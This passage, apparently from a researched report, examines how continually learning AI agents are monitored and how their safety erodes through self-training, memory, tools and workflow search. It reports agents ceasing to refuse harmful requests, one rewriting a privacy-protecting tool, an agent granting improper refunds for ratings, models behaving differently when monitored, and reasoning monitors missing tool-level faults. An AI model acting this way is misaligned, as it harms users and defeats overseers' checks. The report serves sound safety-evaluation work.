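Afdideh and colleagues constructed rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular decisions, so the table mostly confirms that the software follows its rules. Some of the rules look questionable. The software approved the round 8 candidate even though it was less sensitive than the one in round 7. Afdideh and colleagues report that simpler rules without the separate alarm would have sent the round 8 candidate to clinicians. In round 9, the model wrongly flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, up from 6.7% originally, and passed because the rules required a specificity of only 60%. The thresholds are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own.

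A separate experiment used real differences between two hospitals, with 100 batches of patients from each at every batch size. The score of 0.30 that counts as minor drift gave these results:

| Patients per batch | Batches from the second hospital detected | False alarms at the first hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 200 | 11% | 0% |
| 500 | 100% | 0% |

A unit that treated 50 such patients a month would need ten months to fill a batch of 500. But much of this delay comes from the threshold. Even with 100 patients per batch, every batch from the second hospital scored higher than every batch from the first, so a lower threshold would have separated them. A developer would need to choose that threshold using other data, because one picked from these results might fail elsewhere.

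The drift score tests each measurement separately, so it would not change if two vital signs that used to rise together began to move in opposite directions while each kept its old distribution. It also covers only inputs, so it does not measure concept drift, although a fall in accuracy on newly labelled cases could be indirect evidence of it.

The second demonstration used brain scans from different groups of patients and measured how closely the model's outline of a tumour overlapped the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software approved rounds 3 to 7, when the score on the Golden set reached 0.742, and rejected rounds 8 to 12, when the score fell gradually to 0.698. Afdideh and colleagues regard this as an example of guarding against silent degradation.

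However, between rounds 7 and 11 the score on the newest cases rose from 0.892 to 0.931. The model may have been improving for new patients while getting slightly worse for those in the sealed set, or the later scans may have been easier. Running the round 7 model on the later scans would help distinguish these explanations. The decisions were also sensitive to the rules, because a tolerance of about 0.02 would have turned all five rejections into approvals.

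### Late and missing outcomes

Tests that track a model's errors must wait for the outcomes it predicts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that correct answers in healthcare are often expensive to obtain, and that the outcome may not be known yet when a model predicts a distant event. The paper instead monitors disagreement between models and proves that this can detect a harmful change under certain assumptions.

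Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to a classifier that keeps adjusting its weights without ever receiving correct answers. They use the model's own uncertainty as a warning sign. For right-or-wrong answers, the idea in simplified form is

error rate now ≥ share of uncertain answers now − share of answers that were uncertain but correct in the reference

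If the model is now uncertain about 12% of cases, and 4% of reference cases were uncertain but correct, at least 8% of its answers are probably wrong. This assumes that uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. Schirmer and colleagues report reliable detection and no false alarms across several data sets and methods of adaptation. But a model that becomes confidently wrong will have few uncertain answers, so the lower bound may be true but far too low to raise an alarm.

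*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which another model judges many cases and a small number of human-checked cases are used to correct its bias. Suppose the automatic judge finds errors in 4% of unchecked answers. On 100 checked answers, people find six errors and the judge finds three. The judge's error rate on the checked answers is three percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate is 7%. The correction works even with a poor judge if people check a representative sample, but a better judge makes the estimate more precise.

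In an experiment with a small language model, each step provided one checked answer and fifteen unchecked ones. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using checked answers alone. With the strongest judge, the alarm came at about step 450. The researchers allowed a 25% probability of a false alarm, and allowing a lower probability would have delayed the alarm. A developer who needs a much faster alarm will probably have to pay for more human checking.

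### Tests that leak into learning

Barez warned that a system like CodeBot may learn from its own evaluations. If its developer runs the same 600 harmful prompts every week and CodeBot learns from the sessions, it might learn to refuse all of those prompts but still comply with similar requests from users, so its score would rise even as the system got worse.

Testing a disposable copy removes the most direct route for leakage. The developer also has to keep test sessions out of the training logs and test questions out of any document that an agent can search. Leakage can still happen if someone posts a question online. To detect it, the developer can hold back some prompts of the same kind and difficulty and use each only once. If CodeBot refuses 99% of the familiar prompts and 97% of the unused ones, the familiar set has probably stopped being a fair test. Each check needs about 600 prompts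 of each kind to detect a difference that small, so a developer who checks every month has to keep writing new ones.

Keeping a test secret does not help if the system recognises it as a test from its style. According to 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

A developer can partly check whether tests represent real use by having people review a random sample of ordinary sessions and comparing the failure rate with the rate on similar test prompts. A large gap would suggest that the tests are unrepresentative, whether or not the model recognises them. But harmful requests may be rare in real use, so collecting enough of them could take a long time.

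### Monitoring internal mechanisms

Barez proposes monitoring the mechanisms behind refusals, which he compares to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine modifies itself. If researchers had identified, say, fifty internal features that produce refusals, a developer could examine them after every batch of updates. This might take fewer resources than running thousands of prompts.

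Measuring an internal signal could help most with rare failures. Detecting the fall from 99.9% to 99.7% takes thousands of prompts because most of them produce no failure. The developer could measure an internal signal on every prompt, including those the model still refuses. If the signal weakened steadily, the developer might notice long before there were enough failures to detect the fall.

The essay argues for this but reports no experiment, and without mature methods for following a feature through learning, the readings could be misleading. Suppose a detector looks for a refusal signal along one direction in the model's internal activity, and learning turns that direction by 60 degrees. The detector will then register only half the signal. If later layers have adjusted and the model still refuses exactly as before, the developer will get a false alarm.

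Repeated measurement can also miss a failure. Wei, Huang and colleagues froze the weights that seemed most important for refusals, but further training of the other weights could still make the model comply with harmful requests. An inspector who checked only the frozen weights would have found them unchanged. A better check would track whether the refusal features still activate on harmful requests and still affect the answer, though it would miss any mechanism that researchers had not identified.

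A developer could test the proposal on saved versions of a system that had already stopped refusing some requests it used to refuse. If the internal signal weakened several versions before behaviour changed, and stayed steady in systems that remained safe, it would be useful as an early warning. Without such results, an unusual reading is a good reason to bring the next assessment forward, but a normal reading does not justify postponing it.

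## Whether ordinary experience weakens safety behaviour

How closely a learning system needs to be monitored depends partly on whether everyday use weakens its safety behaviours. These are the behaviours its assessment relied on, such as refusing harmful requests or asking before taking a risky action. If only attacks weaken them, the developer can concentrate on keeping attackers away from whatever the system learns from. If harmless work weakens them too, any update could make the system less safe, and there is a stronger case for freezing the system or testing each version.

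Researchers first studied this in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on chosen examples. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that even harmless examples can weaken a model's safety. A common explanation is that safety training comes late and changes a model only shallowly, so later training for another purpose easily overwrites it. Other groups have since found that training a model to be more helpful can make it worse at judging which private details belong in a conversation, and that training it to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

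In all of these cases people chose the training examples. An agent that learns in service produces its own.

### Self-training

Shao and colleagues tested AI systems before and after the systems learned from their own work. Some models had trained themselves using Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and earns a reward when its solution runs correctly. The researchers compared four self-trained models with the original Qwen2.5 models, which have 7 or 14 billion parameters.

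| Starting model | Safe answers to 400 harmful requests (HarmBench) | Safe answers to about 21,300 requests (SALAD-Bench) | Refusals of 160 requests for malicious code (RedCode-Gen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B general | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not reported |
| 14B general | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not reported |
| 7B coding | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| 14B coding | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

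Classifiers supplied with the first two benchmarks judged the answers, and GPT-4o judged the malicious code. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so chance could explain the smallest fall there, but not the falls of six to nine points on SALAD-Bench. The starting models already gave unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests, so they are poor stand-ins for a product with extensive safety training.

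Shao and colleagues also ran the method themselves for 200 training steps, testing the models every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, a pattern that cumulative-sum charts detect well.

The problems the 7B coding model had generated for its own training contained nothing harmful. When the researchers trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, its HarmBench score fell to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after the usual reward-based training. Harmless examples were therefore enough to weaken the model's safety behaviour, and the training method affected how much it weakened.

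Another agent, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising progressively harder tasks. After this training, it completed the unsafe action in 55.3% of 140 risky test cases, up from 39.5%. Some of this increase may come from skill, because its success rate on ordinary tasks in one code editor also rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, and a less capable agent will fail at more harmful tasks too. But the agent also stopped refusing the kind of request it had previously turned down. For example, after training it began inserting a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers.

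### Memory

Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the Qwen3-Coder-480B model, work on 50 software problems over three rounds and write down the strategies that succeeded. They made the same 160 requests for malicious code with and without this memory. Without it, the agent refused 159 requests (99.4%) and one attack succeeded. With it, the agent refused 87 (54.4%) and 33 attacks succeeded. The other 40 replies were neither refusals nor successes, probably because the code was incomplete or irrelevant.

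The two tests differed in more than the memory. The second prompt was also much longer, and it encouraged the agent to use past strategies to complete its current task. Either the length or the encouragement could have made refusals rarer.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on seven models a memory of harmless web or household tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful instructions, as judged by GPT-4o. The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. For example, on one set of web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

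In a version of the experiment where agents kept adding to their memories, GPT-4o's rate reached 51%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length, the rate dropped back to 38%, so the content of the memories caused most of the change.

Zhao and colleagues also examined the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory described how to complete a task but not when to stop. In the household tests, however, between 18% and 39% of the changes, depending on the model, occurred because the memory showed the correct output format, which let the agent carry out an instruction it had previously got wrong. Part of the measured loss of safety was therefore a gain in competence, although the harm to a user would be the same.

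Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, attribute declining trustworthiness to the way agents choose what to remember. A typical agent keeps a strategy if it solved the task, without checking whether it was also safe, fair and protective of privacy. In their tests on harmless maths, science, coding and tool-use tasks, trustworthiness declined overall, though in some areas it only fluctuated.

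A system can also learn behaviour that suits the tasks it learned from but not others. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained a small model to use a coding tool for mathematics and then gave it a series of easy problems. The scoring deducted 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer to an easy problem scored 1.2 points, so skipping the tool raised the net score from 0.5 to 1.0. A correct answer to a hard problem scored 5 points, so using the tool gave a higher expected score if it raised the chance of success by more than ten percentage points.

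After five easy problems, the model's use of the tool had fallen from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on hard problems from 59.2% to 45.2%. Using a coding tool is not a safety behaviour, but asking for approval involves a similar trade-off. It delays every routine task and helps only in the rare case where something is wrong. An agent that sees mostly routine tasks will therefore tend to learn that asking is a waste of time.

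Memory can also change an agent's conduct suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, with the Qwen2.5-72B model playing both customer and agent, and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its conduct was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

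This is a single run with ten test queries, and the ratings may not resemble those of ordinary customers. Shao and colleagues published a scoring prompt that instructs the simulated customer to give high marks only to a sales representative who lies about a product. If they used a similar prompt for the refund test, the agent was learning from a simulated customer instructed to reward bad conduct.

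They also wrote 40 sets of memories by hand in which a bad course of action had a record of success. None of the seven models they tested chose badly without these memories, but with them the models chose badly 71.8% of the time on average. In one run, the number of bad choices ranged from 14 out of 40 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which in one case advised a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. These results show how easily a misleading record can sway a model, but not how often ordinary use produces such a record. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found much lower safety scores with memory than without it, but its test memories were deliberately contaminated, so it has the same limitation.

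Experience can make an agent safer if the agent learns about hazards, and much depends on what it stores in memory. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes an agent for physical tasks, which verifies lessons about risks before storing them. After 60 practice episodes, the agent safely completed 42.2% of 90 test tasks, compared with 17.8% for the same model without the memory.

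### Tools and workflow

Shao and colleagues' results on tools are worrying, but they do not show that safety declined. The researchers ran 25 tests on each of eight models. In each test, an agent did a harmless task, during which it could save a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. For example, it might write a script to unpack an archive and later use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The researchers did not compare them with agents that started afresh, which might have written equally careless code. Saving a tool does make a mistake in it more serious, because the agent can repeat the mistake in every later task.

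The workflow experiment compared the system before and after learning. AFlow ran a 20-round search for a better way to organise Qwen2.5-72B's work on harmless coding problems. After the search, the system's refusal rate on 160 malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The new workflow looked innocent. It asked the model for three solutions and picked one, and the step that picked tended to favour the most detailed answer, which was sometimes also the most harmful. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the last step always preferred code to a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did:

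0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

This is close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so the match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how a system can lose most of its refusals without the underlying model becoming less cautious.

These agents usually got better at their tasks as they became less safe. SE-Agent's success rate on 50 software problems rose from 46% to 60%, and AFlow raised accuracy on its coding problems from 81.6% to 93.3%. A developer who looked only at task success would have approved both changes. Chen and colleagues also warn against treating evidence of capability as evidence of safety.

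### SEABench

Agents behave differently from run to run, so a failure after learning may not have been caused by learning. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave the same tasks to pairs of agents, and only one agent in each pair could learn. The agents were personal assistants with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. They ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 or GPT 5.6 Luna.

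The benchmark has 48 sequences. In each, the agent works through five tasks it can learn from, then takes five safety tests with learning switched off. Depending on the sequence, it can change its operating instructions, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. Nobody attacks it, and each request is harmless in itself, although the user may press for faster or more complete work. One agent rewrote a tool that had removed private details by default so that it removed them only on request.

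| What the agent could change | Safety failures, learning agent | Safety failures, paired agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills | 134 of 240 (55.8%) | 0 of 240 |
| Operating instructions | 93 of 240 (38.8%) | 0 of 240 |
| Memory procedures | 89 of 240 (37.1%) | 0 of 240 |

Das and colleagues were searching for failures, so these percentages do not estimate how often learning agents fail in use. They began with tests that the non-learning agent had passed. A program then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the learning agent failed and the non-learning agent passed. Another model checked whether the failure could be traced to something the agent had learned.

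A search like this can produce a large gap even if learning has no effect. Imagine two identical agents that each fail 24% of tests at random. The chance that one particular agent fails a given test while the other passes is 0.24 × 0.76, or about 18%. With six versions of the test, the chance of finding at least one such result is

1 − (1 − 0.18)^6 ≈ 70%

The check on what caused each failure should remove many of these coincidences, but the findings then depend heavily on its accuracy. Kimi K2.5 ran this check, rewrote the tests and judged every answer, including its own.

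The results for all the versions the search tried are more informative. The learning agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and their partners failed 833 (24.3%). This comparison is still biased against the learning agents, because the program steered towards tests they would fail. Many versions are also rewrites of one another, so the very small p-values that Das and colleagues report overstate the certainty. Still, the result suggests that learning raised a failure rate that was already high under a deliberate search for failures.

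### Remedies

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for several of the losses they found. For self-training, they briefly trained the 7B general model on 1,000 safety examples. For memory, they instructed the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. For workflow, they added an instruction to avoid unsafe answers to the step that selects an answer.

| Remedy | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
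|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety retraining | Safe answers (HarmBench) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memories as references | Refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memories as references | Bad choices with misleading memories | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Safety instruction in the workflow | Refusals of malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of the remedies restored the original level. Safety retraining came closest, ending five answers short out of 400, a difference well within chance. But this model had lost little to begin with, and Shao and colleagues do not report trying retraining on the coding models that had stopped refusing almost entirely. The instruction about memories at least did not reduce performance, since SE-Agent still solved 60% of the software problems.

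A warning worked much better when agents took tools from outside sources. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused 7.3% of the time without a warning and 69.0% when the prompt told it to check for safety, so it still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects.

Another option is to let the agent remember its refusals. When Zhao and colleagues mixed memories of refusing harmful tasks with memories of ordinary work, the agent's compliance with harmful tasks rose much less. However, the agent completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had started to refuse those too.

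Das and colleagues instead tried to stop harmful answers by monitoring the agent's written reasoning. Classifiers screened it for signs of an unresolved risk, such as an unsupported claim in the plan, and a language model then checked the suspicious cases. On held-out examples from Kimi K2.5, the monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones (9.7%).

The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where harmful outputs should be much rarer. If 1% of 10,000 outputs were harmful, the monitor would stop about 71 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 960 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The monitor also caught only 54.8% of harmful outputs when the agent had changed its tools, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the tool. Outsiders cannot use this method on Grok 4.3 because its full reasoning is encrypted.

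The safeguards can learn as well. In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's main model frozen and added two kinds of safeguard that learn. One is a set of written instructions, memories, skills and permission rules that the system revises after every task. The other is a small separate model that judges whether an action is safe. The researchers tested the system on a stream of 1,024 tasks using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and retrained the small model after 512 tasks.

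| Safeguards | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 22.7% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Learning | 14.0% | 76.1% |

On 300 new tasks, with learning switched off, the system had unsafe outcomes 7.7% of the time. This is the largest improvement of any of the remedies, but the main model never learned, so the experiment does not show whether adaptive safeguards can restore safety that an agent has lost through experience. Most of the tasks included a deliberate attack, and after each task the system received feedback from the benchmark on whether it had behaved safely. A deployed agent would seldom get feedback this reliable.

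Safeguards that learn also need assurance. On one outside test, the retrained judge caught more unsafe cases, but the share of safe cases it correctly recognised fell slightly, from 89.6% to 88.4%. Safeguards that learned from users' complaints could also become too permissive, as CodeBot might.

### From experiments to products

These experiments all used simulated tasks, and most tested the agent with openly harmful requests. A commercial product may have filters and account checks that would block many of those requests before they reached the model. SEABench is closer to everyday use because its agents fail during ordinary work, by revealing too much or skipping a confirmation, but its search makes the rates hard to interpret.

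Using models as judges is probably a smaller problem. Human experts who checked Shao and colleagues' tests with misleading memories disagreed with the automatic judge on at most two of 40 answers for each model. A judge that is equally strict before and after learning should also get the direction of a large change right. The results could still be misleading if learning changed the style of the answers in a way that affected the judge's verdicts.

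Shao and colleagues mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since, so the results show less about current products. Newer models also seem to be affected. SEABench found failures in all three of its 2026 models, with rates from 30.0% for GPT 5.6 Luna to 60.8% for Kimi K2.5. There is good evidence that harmless experience can weaken refusals in many agents that lack specific protection, but not enough to say how much this happens in any particular product.

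Live products provide some evidence that learning from users can make a model behave worse. OpenAI trained the sycophantic GPT-4o update partly on users' ratings, and Cursor's Composer learned to avoid difficult edits. But both companies were deliberately retraining a model, and neither case shows refusals weakening through ordinary use.

A provider could test its own agent by running the same harmful prompts twice, once with a typical user's accumulated memory loaded and once with the memory empty. With a dozen prompts in each condition, the test would detect a loss as large as SE-Agent's more than 80% of the time.

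## Whether small accepted updates add up to a large loss

A loss as large as SE-Agent's is easy to detect, but almost any test would miss a loss of half a percentage point. One loss that small hardly matters, though a system that updates itself every day could have hundreds of them.

### Tolerated losses and false acceptances

No finite test can prove that a new version is exactly as good as the old one, so developers usually allow it to be slightly worse. Suppose each version may be up to one percentage point worse than the one before. After twenty updates, the system could be twenty points worse than the original, even though every update was within the limit. Better tests would not prevent this, because the limit allows each of these losses.

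A careful developer would probably lose less. If the developer requires strong evidence that the loss is below one point, a version exactly one point worse will usually fail. But a version half a point worse will pass almost every time if the test is large enough, and twenty such updates add up to a loss of ten points.

Luck can do damage even when the rule tolerates no loss at all. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance that at least one of twenty gets through is

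1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A stricter test lowers this risk but requires more test cases. The figure also applies only if all twenty updates are harmful. If only one candidate in ten is harmful, it takes 200 updates to reach the same risk, or less than seven months of daily updates.

Both problems get worse if the developer compares each new version only with the last accepted one, because a bad version that passes becomes the baseline for the next test. If the developer compares each version with the original instead, the tolerance applies to the total loss rather than to each update separately, and every later test is another chance to catch a harmful change that an earlier test missed.

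### Bio-creep

If drug companies only have to show that each new drug is non-inferior to the one before it, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is clearly worse than the first. Researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined whether bio-creep could happen to medical AI if manufacturers released updates under an automatic rule, much as a change control plan now allows.

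One study simulated a classifier that its developer keeps trying to update. A new version was acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity were each no more than five points below those of the comparison version, and at least one of the two was higher. The study tested six approval rules and ran each simulation 50 times, with new patients supplying test data at every step.

In one simulation, the candidates got slowly worse over 200 steps. Each was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse switched at each step, so any two updates in a row made both worse. In another simulation, which lasted 100 steps, the candidates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between 10 steps of decline and 10 of improvement.

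In the table, an approval is bad if the approved version would be unacceptable compared with any version accepted earlier. The figures are the average number of bad approvals within a 15-step window, at the point in the run where that average was highest.

| Approval rule | Slow decline: final sensitivity | Slow decline: bad approvals | Rise, then swings: final sensitivity | Rise, then swings: bad approvals |
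|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept nothing | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 0 |
| Accept everything | Not reported | Not reported | 71.1% | 15.0 |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 1.18 | 80.1% | 0.02 |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 0.06 | 74.9% | 6.30 |
| Compare with all accepted versions, with a limit on bad approvals | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |
| The same, with a looser limit after clear improvements | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% | 0 |

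When performance declined slowly, comparing each update with the latest version allowed a loss of about seven points. Comparing with the original version prevented that loss but worked poorly when the system had improved first. The original found only about 70% of cases, so a much better version could lose a large part of its gain and still pass.

Only the two rules that compared each candidate with every accepted version did well in both simulations. Unless a bad version passes by luck, a system under these rules can't fall more than five points below the best version it has had, however many updates it goes through. Following the FDA's advice to compare each candidate with both the original and the previous version would prevent a steady slide below the original, but a device that had improved by ten points could still slowly lose all ten.

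The safer rules are slower to accept good updates. When every candidate was four points better on both measures, all the rules that allowed updates ended at about 80% sensitivity, but average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3% under the strictest rule and 77.1% under the rule that compares candidates with the latest version.

The protection also depends on stable conditions. In a simulation where candidate updates looked better at some times and worse at others, the strictest approval rule averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% when the original model was left unchanged. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that controls of this kind limit errors only if the data keep coming from the same distribution.

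Feng and colleagues accept that their rules cannot limit errors indefinitely without blocking too many good updates. They suggest that experts do a full analysis every couple of years, which amounts to re-baselining, and leave the updates in between to the automatic rule.

### Losses behind a rising average

A system can also lose abilities while its overall score goes up. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit their own written instructions and keep any edit that raises the average score. After an accepted edit, agents failed between 2.4% and 45.6% of the problems they could previously solve, depending on the model and the task.

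The researchers then compared the two versions problem by problem and accepted an edit only if it fixed clearly more than it broke. Eight problems fixed and none broken is convincing, but luck alone would produce a split at least as good as five fixed and three broken more than a third of the time. With this rule, edits broke at most 5.1% of solved problems, and final scores were higher. The rule controls the error in each comparison but not over a series of updates.

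If CodeBot's developer tests refusals separately from programming skill, each test needs its own tolerance and its own share of the error allowance.

### Reusing a test set

The bio-creep simulations used new patients for every test. A developer with only one test set will be tempted to reuse it, and reuse makes the set less reliable even if nobody cheats.

Suppose twenty candidate versions of a system are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. On a test set of 1,000 cases, the best of them will typically score about 91.8%. The developer keeps that one, builds the next twenty from it and tests them on the same 1,000 cases. The new versions inherit whatever happened to suit those cases, so the score can climb again while real accuracy stays at 90%. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard corrections account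 for picking the best of several candidates and for testing many times, but not for candidates that depend on earlier results from the same test set.

The effect can be large when the test set is small. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who made 50 attempts to update a model that was already the best possible, using the same 100 test cases each time. The developer learned only whether each attempt had passed, and deliberately kept changing the model in whatever direction had passed before. With an ordinary test at the 10% significance level, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of runs. The model's AUC (a measure of how well it ranks cases by risk) fell by 0.025 on average, although the tests indicated that it had risen by at least 0.02.

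In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest land. The system was not told to exploit its test. Under the simplest rule, it kept the change that scored best on the same 2,000 test cases each round, provided that change beat the current version. Across 30 runs, 75 of about 390 accepted changes (19%) brought no real improvement. With 10,000 test cases, the share was still 17%. The program's real accuracy nevertheless rose by about seven points, because the good changes far outweighed the mistakes.

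Wrongly accepted updates matter more when there is little left to gain. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested small language models that kept any edit to their instructions that raised their score on the same 40 problems. When no real improvement was available, the models accepted 13 to 21 spurious changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. A mature product is probably closer to this case than a new one is.

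Repeated use of ordinary research benchmarks has led to less overfitting than theory suggests. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, attribute this to the simplicity of successful methods. A method that can be described in a few words can't encode much about the quirks of a test set. In their experiments, AI research agents did about as well when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best as they did with fuller feedback.

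When the researchers instead gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, validation results at 38 of 102 checkpoints were more than 10% better than results on unseen data. A learning system rewarded for passing its safety tests would be under similar pressure.

### Dividing the error allowance

The simplest protection against luck is to divide a fixed error allowance among the updates. With a 5% allowance and 100 updates, each test may accept a bad version only 0.05% of the time. Take the earlier example of an updated model that fails in 0.5% of test cases when the limit is 2%. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of cases each test needs:

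m = ln(100/0.05) / (2 × 0.015²) ≈ 16,900

Testing a single update required about 6,700 cases. The number of cases per test grows slowly with the number of updates, and would reach about 22,000 for 1,000 updates. But using a fresh test set for each of 100 updates would require 1.69 million cases in total.

With the exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes, about 800 cases per update would be enough if the model failed four of them, which makes 80,000 in total.

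A developer who doesn't know how many updates there will be can give each update a smaller share than the last. Wu and colleagues suggest 5%/(k(k + 1)) for update k, which gives 2.5% to the first update, 0.83% to the second and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5%.

Later tests then reject more good updates. In one of their calculations, a test with at most 512 observations had a 29% chance of accepting a small improvement at the 5% level, but only a 5% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth update. They also prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test has a fixed limit, the system will eventually stop accepting updates.

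The benefit of dividing the allowance does not always justify this drawback. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one bad update when the system relied on a quick screening test. When each update also had to pass an ordinary test at the 5% level, none of 2,000 runs accepted a bad update, so a stricter division could not have lowered that number.

### Revealing less about the results

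A developer can reuse one test set safely by limiting what its results reveal. If the people and programs that produce updates never learn the results, the same 16,900 cases can be used to test all 100 updates. This is hard to arrange for a system that learns from its own current version, because releasing an update reveals that it passed.

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a testing system that reveals only whether each update passed. After 100 updates there are 2^100 possible sequences of passes and failures, each of which could have led the developer to a different version. Dividing the allowance among all of them sounds hopeless, but the logarithm keeps the cost manageable:

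m = ln(2^100/0.05) / (2 × 0.015²) ≈ 160,700

These cases cover all 100 updates, so the total is about a tenth of what fresh sets would require. A tighter bound for yes-or-no outcomes reduces the total to about 8,800 cases.

Renggli and colleagues also describe an arrangement that needs a smaller test set, in which the developer replaces the set as soon as an update passes. Until then every update has failed, so the developer learns almost nothing about the test set from the results, and 16,900 cases are enough for each set. This suits a system whose updates seldom pass.

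Some methods for reusing a test set add random noise to the scores instead. In the test-reuse study, Feng and colleagues warn that these methods can require far more data than medical developers have. Their own method reveals only whether each update passes or fails. If a good update passes, the test has made no error, so the method can reassign that test's share of the error allowance to later tests.

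In a simulation with 15 possible updates and 800 reused cases, simple division approved an average of two updates, while three versions of recycling approved an average of between 4.5 and 5.5. The best version ended with an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for simple division. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, when the researchers used real intensive-care records to predict dangerous falls in blood pressure.

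Sun and colleagues also reveal only the decision, and they reserve most of the allowance for early rounds, when the largest improvements are usually available. Their method accepted no false improvements in 60 runs. With 2,000 test cases, it raised accuracy by 7.0 points, compared with 2.4 when the allowance was divided equally. With 10,000 cases, the two methods performed almost equally well, so how the allowance is divided matters more when data are scarce.

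### Daily updates

These controls look practical for failures that are fairly common and easy to recognise. By the tighter calculation, 8,800 cases are enough for 100 daily updates, or 88 cases a day. Renggli and colleagues calculated the work needed to meet a stricter requirement, which was to measure differences in accuracy to within one point with 99.99% reliability. If successive versions disagree on no more than 10% of cases, people need to judge only those disagreements, which come to about 2,200 a day, or three hours' work at five seconds each.

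Testing for rarer failures takes many more cases. If the limit were 0.1% and the observed rate 0.025%, the same 100 updates would need about 180,000 cases, and each safety behaviour would need its own set. Medical data can also arrive too slowly. Fibresolve's developers, who typically wait months for a final diagnosis, could not collect enough new cases to test an update every day.

A developer can also make fewer release decisions. CodeBot could learn every day in a private copy and submit a candidate for release once a week. Over 100 days that means 14 tests instead of 100, and about 1,600 reused cases would be enough. Seven small daily losses would also be measured as one larger loss, which is easier to detect. Users would wait up to a week for improvements, and a test set that lasted 100 days could still become outdated as their requests changed.

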